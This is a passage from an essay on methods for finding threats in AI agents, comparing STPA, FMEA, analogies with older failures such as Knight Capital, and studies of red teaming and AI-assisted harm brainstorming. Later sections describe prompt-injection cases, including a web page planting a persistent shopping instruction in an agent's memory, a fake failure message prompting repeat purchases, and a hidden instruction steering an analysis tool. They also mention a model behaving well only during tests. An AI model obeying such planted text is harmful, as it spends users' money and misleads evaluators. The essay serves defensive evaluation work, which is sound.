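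Yamaguchi and Thomas (2019), in *A system safety approach for tomographic treatment*, applied STPA to a machine that sends radiation at a tumour from many directions while the patient moves through it. Another team had already analysed the same kind of machine with FMEA, and had listed the wrong patient as a possible failure and "lack of attention" as the cause. Yamaguchi and Thomas described five scenarios for the same mistake. In one, the intercom connects the operator to the wrong room, so the right patient confirms her name while somebody else is lying in the machine. In another, staff change the schedule at the last minute and forget to tell the operator.

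A hospital can do more with these scenarios than with "lack of attention". Yamaguchi and Thomas propose, for example, that the machine should stay locked until a scan of the patient's wristband matches the treatment file. An AI team needs similar detail to write a test, so this is an advantage of STPA.

The comparison by Yamaguchi and Thomas is weaker evidence that STPA uncovers more than FMEA. They knew the results of the FMEA, which had focused on human error, and Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook. They write that STPA can identify "a larger set of causal scenarios", but they count 10 scenarios from STPA and 30 potential causes from FMEA. A scenario may contain several causes, so these counts neither support nor refute the claim.

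Other comparisons have mixed results. In *Using a systems-theoretic approach to analyze safety in radiation therapy*, Silvis-Cividjian, Verbakel and Admiraal (2020) compared 142 potentially unsafe commands with the results of an earlier HFMEA, but they call their work a preliminary assessment. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favors STPA over functional hazard analysis, which examines how each function of a system could fail. But Sardar Muhammad Sulaman of Lund University and his colleagues found that FMEA and STPA gave similar results for a system that helps cars avoid collisions. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security*, on autonomous ships, mentions a mobile robot study that rated STPA above bow tie diagrams but still recommended both.

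A second analysis of a system usually finds something the first one missed, whatever the method. When the second antibiotic team repeated the FMEA, it found 33 failures the first team had not listed. To show that STPA is better at finding hazards, researchers would have to compare it with a new FMEA by different people, not just with the old one.

### Method, people or time

The difference between the warfarin lists could come from the method, the people or the time. The HFMEA group had about three times as long as the SWIFT group and listed 11 more risks. But the HFMEA group spent some of that time rating the risks, so the figures do not show how many risks the SWIFT group would have found in another four hours. The SWIFT group may have been running short of time, since it listed 16 risks for the first of the seven steps and only five for the last, while the HFMEA group listed eight for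 the first and 12 for the last. Nine of the ten participants said they would have liked more time.

But extra time cannot explain why the HFMEA group missed 33 of the SWIFT group's risks. If only time mattered, the longer list should have contained nearly everything on the shorter one. Much of the difference must come from the method or the people, and the antibiotic teams show that the people alone could account for it. The method may still have made a difference in the clinic.

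A better experiment would need at least four similar groups with equal time, two using SWIFT and two using HFMEA. If the two SWIFT lists resembled each other more than they resembled the HFMEA lists, that would suggest the method affects which hazards a group finds. The warfarin service had only ten eligible people, too few for this experiment. An AI company with a few hundred employees could run it on one of its own products in a day or two.

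Lack of time can also prevent a workshop from happening, so a two-hour workshop that takes place is more useful than a six-hour one that the team keeps postponing. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* reports on a six-month trial in hospital care for children and adolescents. Staff proposed 19 topics for FMEA but completed only eight analyses, and lack of time prevented seven of the others.

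If an evaluation team has ten people available, the evidence favours splitting them into two groups of five that do not talk to each other until both have finished. The second group is likely to add many threats even if it uses the same method as the first. If the two lists have little in common, many threats are probably still missing. A large overlap is less informative, because both groups may have found only the obvious threats.

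Two workshops found 110 of an estimated 190 risks (58%) in an established clinic, where staff knew every step from experience. Nobody has that kind of experience with a new AI agent, so a company has no reason to expect two workshops to find the same percentage of the agent's threats.

The groups should also differ in what they know. Two groups of engineers from the same office may leave out the same thing, just as both antibiotic teams left out missed doses. One group could include a fraud investigator and the other someone who answers customer complaints. It would also help for each group to draw its own diagram, although this makes the lists harder to match. The person who answers complaints might include the courier and the bank, because customers call her about them every day.

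## Analogies with older technologies: the procedure and its tests

An evaluation team can make up for some of its inexperience with a new AI agent by studying how older machines failed. People have long used machines that spend money, carry out orders or run unattended, and investigators have documented many of these machines' failures. The team can go through these failures and ask which ones could also happen with the agent.

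### When an analogy supports a conclusion

Every analogy has a source, the case people already know, and a target, the case they want to understand. Someone who argues by analogy points to features that the two share and concludes that what happened in the source could also happen in the target. The argument works only if those features helped cause it in the source.

A share-trading program is a more useful analogy for a shopping agent than a vending machine is, because the agent could fail in the same way as the program. Both place orders with other people's money, faster than anyone can check them, and rely on a message to confirm that an order has gone through. If that message goes missing, either may order again. A vending machine looks more like the agent, since both take a request and a payment and deliver a snack, but it fails when a coil jams or a coin gets stuck, and the agent has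 no coils or coins.

The psychologist Dedre Gentner called this matching of relations "structure mapping" in the 1980s. She argued that a good analogy carries over a connected set of relations, such as "a missing receipt leads to a second order", and leaves out what the objects look like. Appearances can still affect which cases come to mind, so a team that waits for an analogy to come to mind may choose the vending machine.

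### From an old failure to a new entry

A team can use an analogous risk register in five steps:

1. Choose several older technologies that do something the AI system also does.
2. From each failure record, extract what went wrong together with its cause.
3. Map the cause to the AI system by asking what could play the same role there.
4. List the differences between the two technologies, and ask whether any of them breaks the chain from cause to harm.
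5. Keep the entry, alter it or drop it, and write down the reason.

Koessler and Schuett drew on finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories for assessment techniques. A team looking for past failures instead can choose its sources according to what its system does. The shopping agent can be compared with automated trading, where machines have spent money too fast for people to follow, and with card payments, which have a history of theft. Hospital pumps that deliver a drug at a programmed rate are a less obvious source, but like the agent, they can carry out a wrong instruction exactly.

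In the second step, the team has to describe the cause broadly enough to cover more than the old technology, but specifically enough to derive a test from the description.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of its programs began making trades that nobody had requested. Knight took 45 minutes to stop it and lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, described the events in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

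The program was a router, which splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to the exchanges. Its servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

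In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace the old function. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a counter and went on sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades.

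A team could write down "a technician forgot a server" as the cause, but this is too narrow to be much use for an AI agent, and "human error" is too broad. Knight had itself drawn too narrow a lesson from an earlier accident. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test when real trading began on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that one system and added the test data to a checklist, but it did not ask more broadly what would stop any of its systems from sending wrong orders. The SEC criticised it for preventing only a repeat of the exact problem.

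The order describes several causes between these extremes that could exist in another technology. For example, the component that sends orders may not receive confirmation that they have been carried out, or a function that everyone believes was removed may still be present and able to be switched on.

One entry to keep comes from the Knight case, where another part of the system had registered that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received this information. The same could happen to the shopping agent if a shop sends the receipt to the user's email, which the agent cannot read. The agent might then see a page that is still loading and order the cake again.

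The team listed repeated purchases within the first few minutes, but did not identify a cause. The Knight case supplies one, and it also shows which safeguards were missing. Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to any system that could block orders. The team can therefore withhold the receipt in a fake shop and count how often the agent orders again. It can then set a spending limit of $100 and check that the payment system refuses any order above it.

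The agent is much slower than a router, and a language model might detect that it is buying the same cake for the third time. These differences may reduce the harm, but they don't remove the cause, so the entry stays.

The Power Peg entry has to be altered to apply to a trained model. Power Peg did damage because a signal had acquired a new meaning while code that responded to the old meaning was still in place. A trained model has no unused function stored in a file, but it may keep an old habit that later training only covered up. Suppose the company once trained the agent to buy at once whenever a request contained the word "express", then abandoned the feature and trained the agent always to ask first. A year later, the company introduces express delivery. If the old habit remains, a user who asks for express delivery may get a cake that she never approved.

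Knight could have deleted Power Peg and then checked that it was gone from each server. A company cannot inspect a model this way because, according to Wisakanto and colleagues, the decision rules of modern AI are opaque, "evolved rather than designed", and often change with further training. The team therefore has to replace the instruction "delete unused code" with a test. It could keep a list of the phrases that triggered special behaviour in earlier versions and try all of them on each new version. The Knight case is a reason to run this test, but it does not show that a model would have such a habit.

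Knight's trades also moved prices. In 37 stocks, they made up more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones. The matching threat, a runaway shopping agent that drives up the price of flour, is an entry to drop.

On an exchange, each trade helps to set the next price, but a supermarket sets a price and keeps it until somebody changes it. A runaway agent would empty the shelf long before it affected the price. The chain breaks between the order and the price, so the team drops the entry and notes why. If the company later allows the agent to bid in online auctions, that reason no longer holds and the team should restore the entry. The medicine shortage from the earlier example stays on the list either way, because it results instead from many agents reacting to the same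 rumour, each working as it should.

The rest of the order yields further entries:

| What happened at Knight | Counterpart for the shopping agent | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Before the market opened, a system sent staff 97 emails naming the old function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them | The agent's log fills with the words "no receipt found", and reading the log is nobody's job | Keep |
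| Staff watched the unwanted shares pile up on a screen that did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy | The user sees a list of purchases without a total or a limit | Keep |
| To stop the errors, staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then ran Power Peg as well | The company returns to last month's model, which it never tested with this month's payment tool | Alter: the fault lies in the combination, so test old models with new tools |
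| The router sold shares that Knight did not own | None, because the agent can only buy | Drop |

The team has taken five entries, to keep or alter, from one order of about fifteen pages, and several already suggest a test. It would still have to collect entries for card payments and drug pumps in the same way.

### Experiments with past cases

The best-known test of reasoning from past cases comes from forecasting research. Green and Armstrong (2004) suspected that people who use analogies without a procedure stop looking once they find one that supports the forecast they already favour. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, they tested whether a procedure would help.

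They sent experts descriptions of eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, such as a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover bid and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. Each came with three to six possible outcomes. Some experts simply chose the outcome they expected. Others first listed as many similar cases as they could, noted similarities and differences, rated each case for similarity from 0 to 10, and stated which of the possible outcomes it had resembled. Green and Armstrong then took the outcome of the case with the highest rating as the forecast, whatever the expert personally predicted. The results, averaged over the eight conflicts, were:

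| | Number of forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | – | 28% |
| Unaided judgement | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 97 | 46% |
| – from experts with one analogy | 53 | 38% |
| – from experts with two or more | 44 | 56% |
| – from experts with two or more, and direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

The journal version, Green and Armstrong's *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), gives the same main figures.

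This comparison is flawed because Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random, and they moved 44 forecasts by experts who had tried and failed to think of an analogy into the unaided group. They argue that this favoured unaided judgement, because these forecasts were slightly better than the other unaided ones. But it also left only experts who knew of a similar case in the analogies group. In the takeover and the dam dispute, every unaided forecast came from an expert who had been asked for analogies and had none.

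For the other six conflicts, their tables allow a fairer comparison, between everyone who was asked for analogies and everyone who was not. About 43% of the forecasts were correct with the procedure and 32% without it. The procedure still has an advantage, but it is uncertain because the comparison covers only six conflicts and lacks random assignment.

The benefit of a second analogy is harder to interpret, because the second case may correct the first, or people who can name two cases may know more about such conflicts. Experience in general did not help, since experts with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than the rest. Direct experience of the particular case did seem to help. Forecasts based on something the expert or someone close to them had lived through were correct 49% of the time, compared with 37% for cases known from other accounts. This is a reason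 for an evaluation team to invite someone who was at a trading firm when its software failed, and not just someone who has read about it.

In 22 cases, experts predicted something other than what their own analogies implied, and 25% of these predictions were correct. Green and Armstrong's rule, applied to the same analogies, would have been right 45% of the time. A team that has taken an entry from an old register can make a similar mistake if it drops the entry because "our system wouldn't do that", which is why the fifth step requires a written reason.

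People may also know a useful case and not think of using it. Green and Armstrong retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was designing a school course with a small team. The members expected to finish their proposal in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member how similar projects had gone. He recalled that about 40% of the teams had given up, and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The team took eight years. The experienced member already knew about these projects when he made his own estimate, but nobody had asked him about them.

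A later test, reported in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014), gave a weaker result. Fifty-five experts forecast the outcomes of two government programmes, one that subsidised laptops for students and one that taught parents about internet safety. Twenty used unaided judgement, and 20 used a simpler version of structured analogies in which they made the final forecast themselves. Ten used the Delphi method, in which people forecast separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. The other five recalled analogies over dinner, first alone and then together, and agreed on a forecast.

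Averaged over five questions, the forecasts were off by 95% with unaided judgement, 87% with analogies, 69% with Delphi and 43% in the restaurant group. The improvement from analogies alone depends on one question, how many weeks it would take for half of the students to join. Without that question, analogies raised the average error from 65% with unaided judgement to 72%. One reason may be that the experts had few analogies, about one per programme on average, and some had none. The restaurant group pooled three for one programme and four for the other.

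The restaurant group's success does not show that people should always look for analogies together. It was one group of five highly expert people, and Green and Armstrong found no benefit when their experts consulted others. Pooling cases still makes sense for the same reason as pooling threats, and a team can do it after each member has listed cases separately.

Both studies suggest that close analogies are more useful than distant ones. When Green and Armstrong counted all of an expert's analogies, using four different methods, accuracy fell from 46% to about 40%, so the less similar cases seem to have reduced accuracy overall. In the study by Nikolopoulos and colleagues, experts whose analogies were rated highly similar were more accurate on average than experts with moderately similar analogies or none.

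But these experiments measured forecasting, not threat finding. A forecaster must choose one answer, so a poor analogy can replace a good one, whereas on an evaluation team's list it only adds an entry that somebody must check and drop. A distant source is worth using if it yields one real threat that the close sources do not contain. The drug pump, for example, may suggest that a user who types 20 instead of 2 will get 20. The figures support asking for several cases and writing down the differences, but no experiment described here counted such threats, so the figures do not show how many a team will find that way.

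### A catalogue of break-ins

Computer security has one of the most detailed failure records of any field. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of how attackers behave in real break-ins. It divides this behaviour into tactics, the attacker's aims at each stage, and techniques, the ways of achieving them. For example, getting into a network for the first time is a tactic, and sending an employee a personalised phishing email is a technique for doing so.

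Murray and colleagues, whose method for estimating yearly harm appeared earlier, use ATT&CK to divide an attack into steps. They include only tactics whose failure would stop the attack, estimate how often attackers succeed at each without AI, and ask experts how a model of a given ability would change that figure. They applied this method to ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand money. In their estimates, gaining higher privileges on a machine was a greater obstacle than moving from one machine to the next for attackers without AI, but a smaller one for attackers with the best AI agents of late 2025.

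In this analogy, the steps carry over but the numbers change. The numbers are nine experts' opinions about one kind of attack, and the calculation assumes that defenders do not improve. The more lasting lesson is that a defender who knows only the old record may guard the wrong step.

ATT&CK can also help a team find attacks on the AI system itself. One of its tactics is persistence, in which attackers try to keep their access after the victim restarts the machine or changes a password. A team can ask how somebody would persist inside the shopping agent. If the agent keeps notes about the user's preferences, a web page could trick it into writing "always buy from this shop". The agent would still follow that note months after visiting the page, even if the user had restarted it.

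Wisakanto and colleagues list this kind of attack, called memory poisoning, among the new ways in which agents can fail. The attacker plants a sentence instead of a program, but the aim is old, so someone who had never heard of memory poisoning could have found it by asking about persistence. MITRE has adapted ATT&CK in a similar way, on a larger scale, in ATLAS, a companion catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS keeps much of ATT&CK's structure and adds techniques that do not apply to ordinary software, such as corrupting a model's training data.

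Like STRIDE, ATT&CK covers only attacks, so a team that worked only from it would find the planted note and miss the lost receipt.

### The reactor study and the stuck valve

Some writers on AI risk borrow nuclear power's way of searching for failures rather than a list of failures. US regulators had long argued that a reactor's physical barriers would contain the radiation even in the worst accident. In 1966, experts recognised that the molten core of a large reactor could break through those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that such an accident was possible but very unlikely, which required estimates of its probability.

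The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) was the first systematic attempt to trace the chains of failures that could melt a reactor's core and estimate how likely each chain was. Designers and regulators had concentrated on dramatic accidents, above all the sudden break of a large pipe, but the study found that small leaks, and everyday disturbances followed by further faults, contributed more to the risk.

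The Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania began in March 1979 with an everyday disturbance, when the water supply to the plant's steam generators failed. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours while the operators believed it was shut. Part of the core melted, although the leak was small and no large pipe had broken.

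This history shows that a systematic search can move attention from the accident people fear most to a likelier one that looks unimportant. But it is a single case, and people remember it partly because it turned out this way. WASH-1400 examined two other plants and did not predict this accident. Critics attacked its probabilities, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had published the study, withdrew its support for part of it two months before the accident. The study also did not prevent anything at Three Mile Island, since knowing that small leaks matter was not enough without training operators to recognise one.

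The claim that the method would do the same for AI is itself an argument from analogy, so a team can test it with the same five steps. The search worked for reactors because engineers could trace how one failure leads to another and find records of how often a valve sticks. Tracing failures this way should also work fairly well for the shopping agent. A team frightened by the agent that put a machine gun in its basket might work through an ordinary order and find that a slow website and a lost receipt are likely to harm far more users.

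The probabilities carry over less well. A valve does not change how it sticks, but Wisakanto and colleagues point out that developers can change a model's behaviour with each release, and that the system may develop ways to fail that its designers did not foresee. They compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. A failure rate measured in March may therefore be wrong by June. The team should keep the method of tracing chains, but apply each probability only to the version of the model it was estimated for.

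### What an old record leaves out

Relying on a single analogy can end the search too early. Green and Armstrong describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine. Officials considered only the port of Milford Haven in Wales, which they thought was the most comparable site. Two researchers objected in 1986 that Milford Haven had not operated for long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later, the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. Milford Haven may have been the closest match, but its clean record was too short to prove much. The closest match for a new AI agent is likely to be last year's agent, which has an even shorter record.

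The usual remedy is to use several sources, but this does not help if the same people choose and interpret them all. Green and Armstrong later ran into this problem themselves when they used 26 past alarms to forecast the outcome of the alarm about global warming. In a 2013 blog post, *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, the statistician Andrew Gelman checked the two cases he knew well. For one of them, radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, Green and Armstrong had coded the forecasts of harm as wrong in direction. That would mean radon in the home saves lives, but the usual view is that it causes several thousand cancers a year in the United States. Gelman also doubted that limited risks such as radon and power lines were comparable to climate change.

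A reader of the blog noticed that Green and Armstrong coded none of the 26 forecasts as accurate. This may be partly because they asked experts for cases of "widespread alarm", which may have brought false alarms to mind. An evaluation team that asks "When has trading software gone wrong?" will likewise hear about bugs rather than fraud. The team can reduce the problem by letting people with opposing views nominate the sources and having a second person extract the causes without seeing the first person's notes.

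Even a careful reader can learn only what somebody chose to record. The SEC brought the Knight case under a rule that requires brokers with market access to have certain controls, so its order describes the missing controls in detail. It does not explain why Knight left an unused function on its servers for nine years, or whether the technician was in a hurry. The investigators had to prove that controls were missing, so a team that knew only the order might conclude that accidents come from missing controls.

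Knight's own records were worse. When the rule came into force, the firm reviewed its risks mainly by listing its existing controls and confirming that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, so anyone who borrowed its register in July 2012 would have found nothing about the failure that cost the firm $460 million a few weeks later.

Industries also count different kinds of harm. Brokers record losses in dollars, so a team won't find the danger to the guest with the nut allergy by reading trading records. It is more likely to find it in drug pump records, since hospitals count injured patients. This is another reason to choose industries that have different things to lose, and to ask the people who kept the records what they saw but did not write down.

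Finally, a failure that has never happened cannot appear in any record. For example, no broker has reported a trading program that learned, without anyone intending it, to behave well only during tests. Wisakanto and colleagues consider patterns from older, more confined technologies insufficient for AI, because AI systems can act outside the setting their makers planned for, and can act faster and on a larger scale.

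The fourth step of the procedure partly meets this objection. A team lists differences to see whether an old failure still applies, but it can also ask what new failure each difference makes possible. Knight's router processed orders and confirmations in a fixed format, whereas the shopping agent reads whatever a page displays. So a dishonest shop could take the payment and then show the message "Your order did not go through. Please try again." The agent would buy a second cake and perhaps a third, and the shop could blame a technical fault. Knight never had this problem, and the trick needs no access to the agent's software. The team can build the page in an hour and count how many cakes the agent buys.

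## Tests of directed and open-ended search on AI systems

Once a company has a working agent, the evaluation team can also look for threats by trying to make it misbehave, which security specialists call red teaming. The team can let its testers try whatever they like, or it can assign each of them a target, much as a facilitator assigns guidewords. Researchers have done both with chatbots. They have also had people draw up a list of harms with suggestions from language models.

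### When testers may try anything

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, asked 324 American crowdworkers to talk to Anthropic's chatbots and try to make them say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The workers saw a few example topics but chose their own, and made 38,961 attempts. Reviewers labelled a random sample of 1,000 attempts with up to two of 20 topics each. The most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and non-violent wrongdoing such as lying. A map of all the attempts also showed small groups that surprised the researchers, including some subtle efforts to obtain misinformation.

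The reviewers often had to use the label "other", so the free search apparently reached harms that a list of 20 topics would have left out. But the researchers saw no attempt to obtain harmful code, although the chatbots' training data included code. Ganguli and colleagues did not mention code in the instructions because they wanted to leave room for creativity. In informal tests, Anthropic's own staff also found successful kinds of attack that do not appear among the 38,961 attacks.

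The workers searched less widely than that number suggests. About 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attempts. The researchers paid for each set of five conversations, and some workers repeatedly reused one template, changing only a word or two.

The instruction may also have narrowed the search. Someone told to make a chatbot say offensive things will probably think of insults long before thinking of a program that deletes files. If the shopping team asks its testers to "make the agent do something dangerous", it can expect many orders for weapons and drugs, and perhaps none for a cake with nuts.

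### When testers have a target

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) took the opposite approach. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot. A program wrote the instructions for each conversation by combining up to five elements at random: a rule the chatbot should break, how hard to push, what kind of use to imitate, a topic of the tester's choice and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a group of people to target. For example, a tester might be told to pose as someone looking for information and push gently for a stereotype about Asian women.

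The researchers then compared the range of these conversations with that of older, freer red teaming. They took up to 4,000 conversations each from their own study, from the crowdworkers' attempts and from an event at the hacker conference DEF CON. They added conversations that ordinary users had flagged because a chatbot behaved badly. A program sorted all of them by content into 20 clusters. These percentages follow from the published counts:

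| Conversations | Largest clusters | Share in the three largest | Share in the two clusters that users flagged most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, free choice | Help with malicious acts; creative and sexual writing; crime | 52% | 0.6% |
| DEF CON, free choice | AI training and refusals; personal and financial data; passwords | 43% | 0.7% |
| Assigned targets | Gender bias; racism; medicine | 56% | 1.3% |
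| Flagged by users | Advice; software and images; refusals | 55% | 44% |

The paper's figures do not support the claim in its abstract that generated instructions improve coverage. The testers with assigned targets concentrated on a few topics about as much as the others did, and Weidinger and colleagues themselves describe the coverage as "similar" in a caption. The figures better support the more modest claim in their discussion that free instructions did not lead to a broader search than detailed ones, and that detailed ones let the researchers decide where the testers looked. The researchers asked for gender and race in the instructions, and most of the largest clusters concerned those topics.

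Even the modest claim rests on a loose comparison, because the three sets of red-teaming conversations come from different people, chatbots, tasks and years. The researchers acknowledge that they did not run a controlled experiment. The sorting program may also have grouped some conversations by style instead of subject. A proper test would randomly split one group of testers, give half of them open-ended instructions and the other half assigned targets, and have everyone use the same chatbot for the same amount of time.

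The last column is the most useful for an evaluation team. Two clusters, advice and software, contained 44% of the conversations that users had flagged, but red teamers of every kind had spent about 1% of their conversations or less on them. Testers with assigned targets could not upload files, which may explain part of the gap, and users may flag an answer because it is useless rather than harmful. Still, people trying to attack a system seem to neglect what can go wrong when someone simply asks it for help. A team that wants to find failures like the wrong medication reminder or the late cake should have some testers just use the agent.

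Assigned targets also let the researchers compare how often the chatbot failed for each combination of race and gender, because the program had combined the two at random. The chatbot was not significantly more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about any one race or gender, but it produced more stereotypes about some groups of non-white women than about white men. A free search can find an example of this, but it cannot easily show a pattern, because testers do not try each combination equally often.

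The number of failures also depended on who was judging. Members of the targeted group judged that the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of the conversations they read, compared with 41% for other people. However, members of the group who attacked the chatbot in this study were no more successful than other attackers.

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), people who are the targets of stereotypes tried to get a language model to produce them. Most were surprised at how readily it did. This is useful to know, but what surprised them was the severity of a known problem, which the researchers had chosen as the subject before testing began.

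### Language models that suggest harms

Before testing starts, a language model can also suggest what to put on the list. *Farsight* (2024) describes a tool of the same name for people who build AI products. From a description of what the product does, a language model proposes uses for it, people each use would affect, and harms to those people. The researchers compared two versions of the tool with a written guide to 20 categories of harm. Their 42 participants all worked at Google.

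In 25 minutes, people listed about four more harms with the tool than with the guide. This count includes any of the tool's own suggestions that participants kept, so it partly measures how fast people can approve a list. Participants also looked for harms without help before and after using the tool or the guide, which gives a more informative comparison. Those who had used the full tool found 2.4 more harms the second time on average, those who had used a simpler version found 3.0 more, and those who had used the guide found about as many as before.

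Before using the tool, most participants began their search with ways the product could fail. Afterwards, more of them began with the people who might use the product, and users of the full tool in particular thought more about people it would affect indirectly. In this case, participants seem to have learned a way of searching from the suggestions instead of ending their search there. But each group had only 14 people, the two unaided tasks were very similar, and participants did the second right after using the tool.

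The study gives weaker evidence about the quality of the additional harms. Raters found them no more likely or severe than the harms people had listed with the guide, but the raters agreed so little that their ratings could easily hide a real difference. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. One harm received severity ratings of 1, 3 and 4 out of a possible 4.

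Some suggestions were far-fetched. The tool proposed that swindlers might use a mathematics teaching program to explain investment schemes to their victims. Some participants called this unrealistic, and others thought it gave them ideas. Another product detected abusive language. The tool suggested that moderators might use this product to remove posts and that hate groups might use it to find recruits. One participant combined the two suggestions and added that the hate groups could send the moderators death threats.

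*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) tested AI help in ten group workshops in 2025. The 54 participants discussed either a chatbot companion or a system that allocates donor kidneys. Half of the workshops had a tool, based on the language model GPT-4.1, that gave hints when asked, refined and sorted ideas, and found reports of real incidents.

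| | Risks without AI | Risks with AI | Novelty without AI (1 to 3) | Novelty with AI (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot companion | 80 | 96 | 1.80 | 1.83 |
| Kidney allocation | 42 | 46 | 1.70 | 1.80 |

Neither difference in novelty was significant. Govers and colleagues write that AI help led to 48% more results for the chatbot, but this includes benefits and countermeasures. The number of risks rose by only 20%. The risks that groups thought of themselves were more often about society and the long run, while the AI's were mostly about what the model can do. The researchers had also built a taxonomy of six kinds of risk into an early version of the tool, to fill in categories that a group had neglected. Some of the ideas that seemed to come from the AI may therefore have come from this taxonomy.

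The workshops also compared free brainstorming with two structured methods. In one, the group keeps asking what would happen next, and in the other it imagines what a particular user sees, hears and feels. Govers and colleagues report a clear advantage for the structured methods with the chatbot. But each of the ten workshops used a different combination of topic, method and AI help. Two hospital teams using the same method shared only a third of their entries, so one workshop per combination cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people.

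### Whether people stop at the suggestions

An evaluation team might worry that people will stop thinking of their own threats once they have read a fluent list, and participants in these studies shared that worry. In Govers and colleagues' workshops, one group did not want to use the AI until it had its own ideas, and one participant noticed that people became "less critical" of the AI's suggestions when time was short. Fewer than a quarter of the final ideas came directly from the AI.

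*Privy* (2025), on a tool that suggests privacy risks, reports similar precautions. One participant listed their own ideas first to avoid bias. But others copied the tool's output into their assessments unchanged, and one warned that beginners would be more likely to do so.

Suggested categories of harm can also lead people to list threats that aren't there. In *ECHO* (2025), annotators matched short scenarios with categories of harm. They occasionally chose violence for scenarios in which nobody was violent, perhaps because it was one of the options. Similarly, a team testing a shopping assistant with "financial ruin" on its checklist may record that harm when the assistant has only ordered the wrong cake.

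None of this shows how many threats people miss because they have seen suggestions. Researchers could measure this by omitting some known threats from the AI's suggestions, as proposed earlier for catalogues.

Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, came closer to testing this. They first had a language model play many people with a stake in a chatbot companion, such as a parent, a pharmacist and a policy maker, who passed their ideas on to one another. Then 40 young chatbot users in 11 teams looked for risks. Six teams started with a list produced by the simulated group, and five with a list written by people who work with AI. The teams with the simulated group's list found more risks, including more that affect society as a whole. But every team started with a list, so the experiment cannot show whether either list kept people from thinking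 of other risks.

The researchers also compared the simulated discussions with 244 risks that 45 practitioners had listed in workshops. Only 108 of these (44%) matched risks the language models had produced. The models did not produce the other 136, which is a good reason not to replace workshops with simulated discussions.

Zhou and colleagues used only the 108 matched risks to score the different versions of their system. The best version scored about 1.1 points higher for novelty, on a five-point scale, than a single language model asked to act as an expert. The score therefore shows which version came up with the practitioners' more original ideas, and a threat that no practitioner had thought of could not count. One risk with the highest possible novelty score, that users might come to rely on the chatbot too much and neglect real friendships, was already in the literature, as the researchers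 note.

Engineers have begun to use language models for the formal methods too, including STPA, which looks for unsafe commands. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to one of these language-model tools. The hazards it identifies include a report sent while the tool still shows errors, results that come from different model versions without anyone noticing, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. The paper claims that classical STPA never raises these hazards, but its own analysis uses the usual STPA questions. The hazards are new because people had not been asking those questions about the tool.

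The tampered description is a risk for any team that uses a language model this way. Suppose the shopping team pastes a payment company's manual into its analysis tool. If someone has hidden an instruction in the manual to describe the payment page as safe, the model could follow it and produce a worksheet that looks complete but omits a threat. The team's own list already includes planted instructions, but those target the agent rather than the evaluators.

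### When a program does the probing

A program can also do the tester's job. Ganguli and colleagues describe a 2022 system by Perez and colleagues that used one language model to attack another. The attacks led the target chatbot to discuss some groups of people offensively, reveal personal details, and leak private text from its training data. Ganguli and colleagues found similar harms among their crowdworkers' attempts. The similarity is not very surprising, because Perez and colleagues started their system with attacks that people had written.

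Zhou and colleagues argue more generally that automated red teaming relies on predefined threat models, though they consider it very good at finding technical weaknesses. Their objection can also apply to an automated audit without a fixed list, because the audit's opening instruction can act as a taxonomy.

Suppose a second model plays the customer and the shops, and tests the shopping agent all night with a single instruction to look for anything worrying in how the agent handles money. It may well find a new way for the agent to pay twice, but it is unlikely to find the agent buying the cake with nuts, because it was told to look for problems with money.

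Scoring the results can narrow the search again. Ganguli and colleagues trained a model to score how harmful an answer was, using crowdworkers' choices between pairs of answers. Since the researchers saw no attempts to obtain harmful code, the scoring model had little chance to learn to recognize it. If a team reads only the hundred transcripts with the worst scores, it may miss a new kind of harm that the auditing model found.

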